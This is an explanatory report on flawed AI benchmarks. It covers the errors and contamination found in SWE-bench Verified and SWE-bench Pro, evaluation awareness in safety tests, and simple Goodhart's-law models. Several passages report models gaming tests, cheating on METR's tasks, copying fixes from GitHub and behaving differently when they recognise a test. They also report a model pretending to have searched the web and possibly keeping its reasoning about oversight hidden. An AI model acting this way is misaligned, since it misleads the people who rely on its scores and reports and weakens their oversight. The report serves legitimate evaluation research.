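Companies sometimes kept citing a benchmark after errors were found in it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29 per cent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of academic knowledge, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60 per cent of that year's mentions of the test came after this estimate. A company that dropped the test while its competitors kept it would have had no score to show beside theirs in its chart.

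## SWE-bench: the rise and withdrawal of a coding benchmark

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that it had helped create and that developers routinely quoted when announcing new models. It recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, instead, but withdrew that recommendation five months later. Both tests grew out of SWE-bench, which a group based mainly at Princeton University published in October 2023.

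### How a bug report becomes a score

Programmers who share a project often keep its code on the website GitHub. A user who finds a bug writes a report, called an issue. A programmer then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version. Many pull requests also add tests, which are short programs that run the code and check the result.

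Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned these records into a benchmark, *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests and kept only the cases where at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it. This left 2,294 tasks, about one pull request in 40.

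The model receives the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. It writes a patch, which is a list of lines to add and remove. A program applies the patch and runs the tests that failed before the original fix, along with those that passed before it and should still pass. The task counts as solved only if every test passes, so a patch that passes 119 of 120 tests gets no credit. The score is the percentage of tasks solved.

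### One task, and a wrong answer that passed

One task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that creating the point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation switched off crashed SymPy with the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". SymPy checks every new point for imaginary coordinates, and with evaluation off, the check treated every number as imaginary. The developers changed the check to reject a point only if a coordinate's imaginary part is definitely not zero.

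An AI tool called CodeStory wrote a patch that skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. The crash disappeared, the benchmark's tests passed and the task counted as solved. But SymPy would now accept a point with a coordinate that really is imaginary. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), Wang, Pradel and Liu exposed the mistake with one extra test that tried to create such a point.

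Wang and colleagues looked for similar errors in the passing patches of three AI tools. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When they ran each project's full set of tests, 7.8 per cent of the passing patches failed. They also had a language model write new tests to compare each passing patch with the developers' fix, and the two behaved differently in 29.6 per cent of cases. A difference isn't always an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6 per cent of them certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11 per cent of all passing patches were wrong, and that counting them as correct raised the tools' scores by about six percentage points.

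### What the score leaves out

Even a perfect set of tests checks only what the code does when it runs, not whether the next programmer can read it or whether the fix suits the project's design. SWE-bench also doesn't require the model to answer a reviewer's objections or decide what needs doing.

The selection rule narrows the work further, because a small bug often comes with a test that fails before the fix and passes after it, whereas a large redesign rarely does. Brand and Denain's review for the research organisation Epoch AI, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), reports that 87 per cent of the tasks in the Verified version are bug fixes and 9 per cent are requests for new features. Nearly half of all the tasks come from the web framework Django. The developers who checked the tasks thought an experienced engineer could finish about 90 per cent of them within an hour.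 That may be optimistic, because in a small trial engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks rated at under 15 minutes.

### From 2 per cent to 81

| Date | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench | 1.96% (Claude 2) |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench | 20% (best on the leaderboard) |
| August 2024 | Verified | 33.2% (GPT-4o) |
| August 2025 | Verified | 74.9% (best) |
| February 2026 | Verified | 80.9% (best) |

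A search program chose some files from the project, and Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, wrote one patch using only those. At one common setting, the search found none of the files that needed editing in almost half the tasks. When given the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.8 per cent of the tasks.

Later systems were agents, in which the model could search the files itself, run commands and correct its mistakes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved between 2.7 and 28.3 per cent of an easier selection of tasks, depending on the software around it. Much of the early rise in scores therefore came from better tools for the same models.

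OpenAI used SWE-bench to judge how well its models could act on their own, an ability it considered potentially dangerous, and it worried that the test understated that ability. For example, one task came from an issue about why a setting called "copy" had no effect. To pass, a model had to produce the exact warning message that the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

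OpenAI hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 tasks. Three developers judged each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them saw a serious problem. This removed 68.3 per cent of the tasks, mostly because a correct fix might fail the tests or the issue was too vague. OpenAI chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. GPT-4o scored 33.2 per cent on them, against 16 per cent on the original set. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the improvement didn't come only from choosing easier ones.

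### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 scores had almost stopped rising. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to determine whether the models or the remaining problems were responsible. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found that at least 59.4 per cent of these problems had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

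In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required a detail that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the issue never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered work beyond the problem described. One SymPy pull request had fixed three bugs, but the benchmark described only one of them and tested the fixes for all three.

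These 138 problems were not a random sample. Models tend to fail problems with unfair tests, so a search through their failures will turn up an unusually large share of bad problems. The 59.4 per cent therefore can't be applied to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, and

$$\frac{82}{500} = 16.4\%$$

is the least that could be faulty. The true share may be higher, because nobody in this audit examined the other 362 problems, where tests might be too lenient.

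A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score 83.6 per cent, less than three points above the best score at the time. Some models have since scored higher. The best of the 18 models tested in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) solved 89.4 per cent. If it attempted all 500 problems, it must have solved at least 29 of the 82, by guessing the missing details or remembering them.

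Brand and Denain had estimated a much lower share of faulty problems, 5 to 10 per cent. Of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems had solved, they inspected 40 and judged 14 invalid. If the same proportion held for all 85, about 6 per cent of the benchmark would be faulty, and including problems that only one or two systems had solved raised the figure to 10 per cent. OpenAI's review was larger and used more reviewers per problem, so its count is probably better. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic's models had led on Verified for most of the benchmark's history, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. But the problems are public, so anyone can check OpenAI's examples. Epoch AI's page for the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed" but still gives the old estimate.

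### What the models remembered

The projects, their bug reports and their fixes had been on the internet for years, so models could have been trained on them. Jimenez and colleagues checked for this contamination in 2023 and found that most models did about as well on issues from before 2023 as on later ones. In its audit, OpenAI used one of its models to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their fixes. Given only a problem's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the description and the exact fix.

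This is strong evidence that developers had trained these models on some of the problems, but it doesn't show how many points the models gained as a result. Memorization probably helped most where the tests were unfair. In one Django problem, the tests required a new option called "edit_only", which the issue didn't explicitly ask for. While working on it, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added an option of that name in about version 4.1. A model that hadn't memorized this could write a sensible fix and still fail. Even the ranking of models near the top of the scale was therefore doubtful, because they may have memorized different amounts.

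### SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced a replacement with harder and more varied tasks. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects. To discourage developers from training on these tasks, Scale AI chose projects whose licences require anyone who distributes modified code to share their changes on the same terms. The best models at first solved about 23 per cent of the tasks, compared with over 70 per cent on Verified. OpenAI found fewer signs of contamination in the new test and recommended it.

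The best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30 per cent of the public tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then had reviewed in two ways. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark, and teams of five engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. Because the filter checked every public task, this estimate does describe the whole benchmark, except for any broken tasks the filter missed.

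A model could score 80.3 per cent with 30 per cent of the tasks broken because not all the broken tasks were impossible. Some had tests so incomplete that an unfinished fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which publishes rankings of AI models, had already dropped the test after some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history. Scale AI later found that one leading model had copied fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

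### Would a maintainer accept the code?

METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to find out whether code that passes the benchmark's tests is good enough to use. They reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models for 95 tasks. The models were released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and nearly all of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, and nobody told them which patches were whose.

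The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human fixes, even though the projects had merged every one of them years before. METR therefore used 68 per cent as the standard. If maintainers would merge 34 per cent of a model's patches, its adjusted score is

$$\frac{34}{68} = 50\%$$

The adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic test scores. Roughly half of the passing patches would not have been merged. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

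The models were at a disadvantage in having a single attempt, since a human programmer can revise a patch after reviewers comment on it. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. It also made acceptance easier by asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would normally require, and by removing leftover debugging files from the patches. Newer models had higher scores and more patches accepted. Acceptance seemed to rise more slowly than the scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR considered only models that had been the best at their release.

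Decisions on real projects show a similar pattern. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which examined agents' attempts to make slow programs faster, reports that maintainers merged 41 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 80 per cent of those from humans. Much of the gap comes from pull requests that no reviewer had approved. Of these, 61 per cent of the humans' were merged, against 12 per cent of the agents'. Some of the humans were perhaps trusted project members who didn't need approval. When a reviewer had approved the change, the two groups' pull requests were merged equally often.

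Maintainers can also misjudge fixes. The same researchers measured 30 merged fixes and found that 18 delivered the promised improvement, while 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. In 17 of 28 fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them was no evidence that the fix worked. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) studied 8,106 bug fixes involving five coding agents and often linked failure to incomplete fixes and failed tests, problems that a benchmark would also catch.

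Goel and colleagues examined the common complaint that AI patches change far more than they need to. On Verified, a typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did, but most of the extra edits added tests or documentation. The researchers then removed pieces of code one at a time and reran the tests to see which were necessary. By this measure, 88.7 per cent of the code in an average AI patch was needed, slightly more than the 86.4 per cent for developers. But this method counts code as unnecessary if the tests still pass without it. When the researchers also checked whether each piece made the program behave more like the developers' version, the models fell 4.5 points behind the developers.

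The study also found that models with higher scores on Verified did not write leaner code. On a second benchmark with longer tasks, higher-scoring models tended to leave more unnecessary code.

### Which faults can be repaired

Many of these faults are in particular tasks or in the grading software, and engineers can fix them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scale AI and Reflection AI did this for the 731 public tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the reviews. When they rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer who had never seen the original tried to solve the task from the new text, and they kept the new version only if that solution passed.

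| Main fault | Tasks repaired | Tasks discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't mention | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the work | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grading software or set-up | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The total of 480 is two-thirds of the benchmark and more than twice OpenAI's estimate of broken tasks. But it includes many changes to grading files and some rewording that corrected no fault, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of the tasks gave wrong results.

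The companies also cut off internet access and began to grade each patch on a clean copy of the project. Before this, an agent could have replaced the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED" and received full marks without fixing anything. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solves all but four of the 642 remaining tasks (99.4 per cent). The repaired benchmark is still useful for comparing weaker systems, but it leaves almost no room to measure further progress by the strongest ones.

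Weak tests are harder to fix. The engineers discarded 33 of the 34 tasks with this fault instead of writing new tests. More time and money would have saved some of those tasks. Running each project's full test suite would also easily catch the 7.8 per cent of bad patches that Wang and colleagues found.

Vague instructions are partly a flaw in the benchmark, but dealing with them is also part of a programmer's job. Failing a model for missing an unstated requirement is unfair, and the V2 engineers usually fixed this by adding the requirement to the instructions. A programmer at work would have to notice the gap and ask. OpenAI points out that people wrote these issues and pull requests for collaboration, often with long discussions between them. When the model cannot ask anyone and a fixed test decides the result, clearer instructions make the marking fairer but the task less like real work.

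These repairs don't enable the benchmark to measure code quality, because a clumsy fix passes the same tests as an elegant one that does the same thing. Benchmark designers could pay maintainers to review every patch, as METR did, but that is slow, and METR's reviewers rejected almost a third of fixes that their own projects had once accepted.

Better tests also cannot measure how well a model decides what to build. Every SWE-bench task comes from a change that the maintainers wanted and merged, so the benchmark contains no requests that a model should turn down.

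## AI safety tests that the tested model can recognise

Unlike coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which measure what a model can do, safety tests also examine what it will do, such as whether it refuses to help with a crime or obeys an instruction it could ignore without being noticed. Testers put the model in an invented situation and infer from its behaviour how it will treat real users. This inference fails if the model can tell a test from real use and behaves better in the test.

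Counting a spruce doesn't change how it grows, but a language model receives a test as text and may recognise from the wording that it is being tested. This matters much less when the test measures ability than when it measures conduct. Knowing that they are sitting an exam doesn't help pupils do long division, but it could change how they behave if the exam were meant to show whether they cheat when the teacher leaves the room.

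### Recognising, mentioning and reacting

Suppose testers give a model a bookkeeper's job and plant evidence of fraud in the files. The model recognises the test if it can tell these files from a real firm's. It doesn't have to be conscious to do this. It mentions the test if it writes, for example, "this looks like a set-up" in its reasoning, the text that many models produce before they answer. It reacts to the test if it reports the fraud but would have ignored the same evidence at a real firm. Researchers often call all three evaluation awareness, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing what it does.

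Researchers measure recognition by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test or from real use. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) did this with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

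Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 transcripts, and got scores from 0.76 to 0.89. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest. But Li and colleagues warn that measurement errors can be larger than the differences between the models. A set of questions chosen to suit one model lowered another's score by up to 0.08. The models also tended to rate real conversations as more genuine if Claude Opus 4.5 had written the answers.

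Asking a model whether it is being tested puts the idea of a test into its input. To find out what a model does unprompted, researchers have another model read its reasoning and flag any mention of a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used both methods on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They also counted "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model, whether or not the model thinks it is being tested.

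| Source of the transcripts | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions a safety test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against instructions) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for exploiting the scoring | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

GPT-5.2 identified almost every test when asked, but unprompted it mentioned a safety test in only about a quarter of the scheming tests and hardly ever in the others. Counting unprompted mentions therefore gives a lower limit on how often the model recognises a test, and asking it gives something closer to an upper limit.

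### What developers have reported

A model can mention tests more often without getting better at recognising them. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study with OpenAI of one stage in the training of OpenAI's model o3. This stage rewarded the model for solving hard problems and came before any safety training. Over the stage, the share of safety tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned such testing rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya reported in a March 2026 article for OpenAI that the model's ability to identify tests when asked did not improve significantly over the same period. The training therefore seems to have made the model more likely to think about tests.

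Models can also recognise more tests while mentioning them less often. The UK government's AI Security Institute compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. When asked after each session, the newer model identified 45.5 per cent of the tests, against 12.5 per cent for the older one. Unprompted mentions fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that a falling rate of mentions is no evidence that a model recognises fewer tests.

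Most of the figures on test recognition in system cards, the safety reports developers publish with new models, are rates at which a model mentions being tested. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that this model also did so more often than its recent predecessors, but that an automated audit suggested the opposite and Anthropic thought the audit was wrong. Forkast reports that Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting. These rates come from different tests and graders, so they can't be used to rank the companies.

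Test results can be unusable if a model often mentions being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) notes that one outside evaluator declined to issue a safety assessment of an Anthropic model for this reason. After releasing Astra, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider this absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

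### Whether recognition changes behaviour

To find out whether a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, researchers have to change that belief while keeping the task the same. One method is steering, in which they add or subtract a pattern in the model's internal activity while it works. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from mentioning tests, the model became more likely in some cases to take harmful actions. Apollo and OpenAI instead edited a model's reasoning, and found that adding or removing thoughts about a test changed how often the model acted covertly.

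*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two other studies that found little effect. One found a gap in compliance of more than 1 per cent in only five of 25 models. In the other, mentions of a test had limited influence on behaviour.

The direction of the effect also varies. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 freely downloadable models 200 harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the plain requests, 13.2 per cent when warned that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2 per cent when told emphatically that the situation was real. Perhaps any statement that the answer matters makes these models more careful, whether or not it mentions a test. In a separate experiment, one model refused outright 16.5 per cent of requests framed as real and 10.7 per cent when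 the same requests were framed as hypothetical. A model that takes a test to be hypothetical may therefore look less safe than it would be in real use.

OpenAI found that o3 often reasoned about oversight and then misbehaved anyway. In some tests it recognised that it was being tested but guessed wrongly which behaviour would score well.

### Tests, exam questions and anything odd

Some apparent recognition is probably only a response to layout. Benchmarks tend to use multiple-choice questions and fixed templates, while real users write more loosely, so a model can tell most test transcripts from real ones by format alone. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separates format from purpose by adding casually worded tests and real requests in benchmark format. When Nayan and colleagues ran 32 models on this material, the best scored only 0.622. A version of Google's Gemma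 2 that had scored 0.676 on ordinary transcripts dropped to 0.508, about the level of guessing. These were fairly small models, and the leading ones may do better. But Williams and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2 relied largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

Models may also label almost anything unusual as a test. When METR tested GPT-5, the model sometimes recognised an evaluation but wrongly attributed it to another organisation, such as the safety group Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya comment that the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 wrongly classed as tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

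Because real conversations far outnumber tests, even an error rate of 5.38 per cent would make most of GPT-5.2's flags wrong. If 1,000 of every million conversations were tests, it would flag nearly all of those and also about 53,700 real ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged conversations would be tests.

Mistaking real use for a test does little harm if the model behaves just as well when it suspects a test. Ivanov, a researcher who designs these tests, argues that it is acceptable for a model to suspect tests everywhere, provided it can't tell them from real use. The mistake is dangerous if the model concludes that nothing it does has real consequences. It might then delete real files, believing they are part of a simulation.

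The suspicion also depends on what the situation rewards. In one of Apollo's tests, o3 learned that a high score would stop its developers from releasing it. As training progressed, o3 reasoned about the evaluation more often in this version, but not in one where a low score would block the release. Schoen and Nitishinskaya conclude that "metagaming" describes this better than "evaluation awareness", because the model seemed to be working out what would earn a reward and often used "training" and "evaluation" interchangeably.

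### Three time horizons for one model

A model can also raise its score by exploiting the way testers mark its work. METR ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

A time horizon expresses ability as a length of task. METR has more than 100 programming tasks that take skilled people from a few minutes to a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. The model attempts each task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

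$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, $\beta$ measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the model has an even chance of success. A horizon of eight hours refers to tasks that take a person eight hours, not to how long the model can run. The model may finish such a task in twenty minutes.

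METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It then had to decide how to score those attempts.

An invented example shows how much the decision can matter. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. With $\beta$ at 0.6, these ten tasks alone would give the horizons in the third column below. The last two columns show what METR (2026) found for Sol.

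| Cheating counts as | Success in the example | Horizon in the example | METR's estimate for Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 3 of 10 | 6 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| No attempt | 3 of 5 | 26 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | 8 of 10 | 79 hours | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally marks cheating as failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. This may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting the cheating attempts as successes credits the model with tasks it didn't solve, and gives a figure far beyond the longest tasks in the set. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The top of the resulting interval is nearly 900 times the bottom. The range was much narrower for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max,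 which METR estimated at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

METR considers none of the three figures for Sol a robust measurement. Exploits don't always distort a result this much. Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent after marking three unintended solutions as wrong. A few such answers hardly change an average over more than a thousand questions, but a time horizon near the limit of the task set depends on a handful of long tasks.

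METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's report. METR writes that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR found the open cheating partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. If a later model appeared to misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave better.

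### Replaying real conversations

The most direct remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use, but adding realistic detail may not be enough. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that whether freely downloadable models recognised a test depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was.

Williams and colleagues instead used real ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed it. They removed identifying details and cut each conversation off after a message from the user. The new model wrote the next answer, and another model checked it for misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 classed 5.12 per cent of these replayed conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.38 per cent for real use.

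The researchers also used the method to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 different ways, and compared the forecasts with what happened after its release. The forecasts had the right direction in 12 of the 13 cases where a type of forbidden content became much more or less common, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. But overall they were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The worst error was in forecasting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2.

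Replaying ordinary conversations also says little about rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10 per cent chance of including it:

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.095$$

Testers invent extreme situations because real ones are scarce. Agents are also hard to replay, since their next step depends on files and websites that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses of those files and services. When that model had enough information about the original session, an AI judge could not tell its imitations from real responses. Outsiders without OpenAI's records can use a public collection of old chats, but forecasts based on it were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

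Developers can also watch a model after release. OpenAI's reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.03 per cent of the ChatGPT answers they sampled. Watching real use avoids the problem of an artificial test, but it finds a harmful action only after the model has taken it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya add that developers may turn the misbehaviour they catch into new tests and improve the model until it passes. That could favour models whose misbehaviour nobody catches.

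### Looking inside the model

Examining a model's internal activity might reveal that it recognises a test even when it doesn't say so. In a test of whether o3 would falsify records, metagaming (reasoning about oversight) fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent between the end of capability training and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI could not yet say whether the model had learned to behave well or had learned to keep its reasoning about oversight out of the text.

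Researchers usually test whether a model recognises tests by using a probe, a simple formula fitted to the model's internal activity to separate tests from real use. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), on a scale from guessing to perfect, a probe scored 0.816 and a formula that used only the length of the prompt scored 0.584. Heidari and colleagues found a usable signal in all six models they examined, but it hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlations were below 0.19.

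That disagreement could mean that the models recognised tests without saying so, or that the probes had detected something else. To tell which, researchers need to know which prompts the model took for tests. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. On a set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5.0 per cent of answers normally and in 94.3 per cent with a statement in the prompt that this was an evaluation. On a general knowledge exam, it appeared in 99.7 per cent of answers normally and in 0.1 per cent with a statement that this was not an evaluation.

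Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol before it appeared, using three methods of examining the model's internals. The best version of each method had median scores of 0.63 to 0.72 across four sets of prompts, and on one set all three did little better than guessing. They conclude that none is reliable yet. They studied only one model, which responded mainly to exam-like questions rather than signs of a safety test, so the methods might do better or worse on recognition that arises without such training.

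Researchers can use steering to run a test as if the model had not recognised it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that when Anthropic suppressed recognition, the model helped more with misuse but its rates of deception changed little. The results for o3 were harder to interpret. In some tests, the misbehaviour stopped whether the model was steered towards "evaluation" or "real use", so its beliefs about being tested can't alone explain the change.

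## The mechanisms the cases share, with simple models

A few mechanisms explain most of what happened to the forests, schools and AI tests described so far. Economists and computer scientists have built simple mathematical models of several of them. These models leave out nearly everything about a real school or forest, but they are useful because they show exactly what must be true for a measure to go wrong.

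### Luck in the score

Suppose each applicant for a job takes a test, and the score is the sum of the applicant's quality and some luck:

$$S = Q + L$$

Suppose each applicant's score is the sum of their quality and their luck. Quality averages 100 and luck averages zero. They are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. An employer hires the people who scored 130, which is 30 points above average. Because quality and luck vary equally, each accounts on average for half of those 30 points. The new staff's expected quality is therefore 115, so they will disappoint an employer who expected 130, even though nobody cheated or changed their behaviour.

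If luck varies more or less than quality does, the expected quality is

$$100 + \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_L^2}\,(S - 100)$$

where $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_L$ are the two standard deviations. With luck half as variable as quality, four-fifths of a high scorer's lead is real.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, illustrates the same effect with a basketball team that picks its players by height alone. The paper describes this as probably the easiest problem of its kind to solve, because a selector who knows roughly how noisy the score is can discount it accordingly. The employer should still hire the highest scorers, since the test gives the best available guess about who is good, but should not expect them to be as good as their scores suggest.

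Central banks made this mistake, at least in part, when they chose whichever definition of money had tracked income best. Anyone who takes the top score among ten equally good chatbots at face value also makes it, because that chatbot's lead is entirely due to luck.

Discounting works only if the errors are of an ordinary size. If a clerk mistakenly adds 100 points to the scores of ten random applicants out of 10,000, an employer who hires the top 1,000 is barely affected, because the new staff are still about 12 points better than average. But an employer who hires only the top ten gets the ten applicants with mistaken scores, whose average quality is 100, the same as the whole pool's. Without the mistakes, the top ten would have been about 24 points better than average.

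El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove a general version of this. The outcome depends on how often very large gaps occur between the goal and the measure. They call Goodhart's law weak if pushing the measure further becomes useless, as in the clerk's case, and strong if it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a version that doesn't assume the goal and the error are independent. This is more realistic, because error often depends on quality. In Chicago, for example, the policies that increased cheating did so in weak classes.

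### Rewarding one task out of two

Luck can make a score misleading even if everyone behaves as before. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) instead studies how people change their behavior when only part of their job is rewarded. It opens with the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. A teacher can spend time on basic skills, which the test measures, or on reasoning, which it doesn't.

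A simplified version of their model needs only a little algebra. On a fixed salary, a teacher willingly spends 10 hours a week on each kind of teaching. The school then offers a bonus of *b* dollars for every extra hour's worth of progress in basic skills. If she adds *x* hours of basic skills, she gives up 0.8*x* hours of reasoning, and the change costs her the equivalent of $x^2/2$ dollars in tiredness and lost evenings. She chooses *x* to make

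$$bx - \frac{x^2}{2}$$

as large as possible, which means $x = b$. Now suppose that an hour of either kind of teaching is worth 10 dollars to the pupils. The bonus itself only moves money from the school to the teacher, so the total gain is

$$10b - 10(0.8b) - \frac{b^2}{2} = 2b - \frac{b^2}{2}$$

| Bonus | Hours on basic skills | Hours on reasoning | Gain to pupils | Cost to teacher | Total gain |
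|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 | 10 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $2 | 12 | 8.4 | $4 | $2 | $2 |
| $4 | 14 | 6.8 | $8 | $8 | $0 |
| $10 | 20 | 2 | $20 | $50 | −$30 |

If basic skills were the teacher's only task, the best bonus would be 10 dollars, the full value of an hour. When the teacher also has to teach reasoning, a 10-dollar bonus is much worse than none, and the best bonus is 2 dollars.

In general, if the two kinds of teaching are worth $v_1$ and $v_2$ an hour, and each extra hour on the measured task takes *k* hours from the other, the best bonus in this example is

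$$b = \frac{v_1 - k v_2}{1 + r\sigma^2}$$

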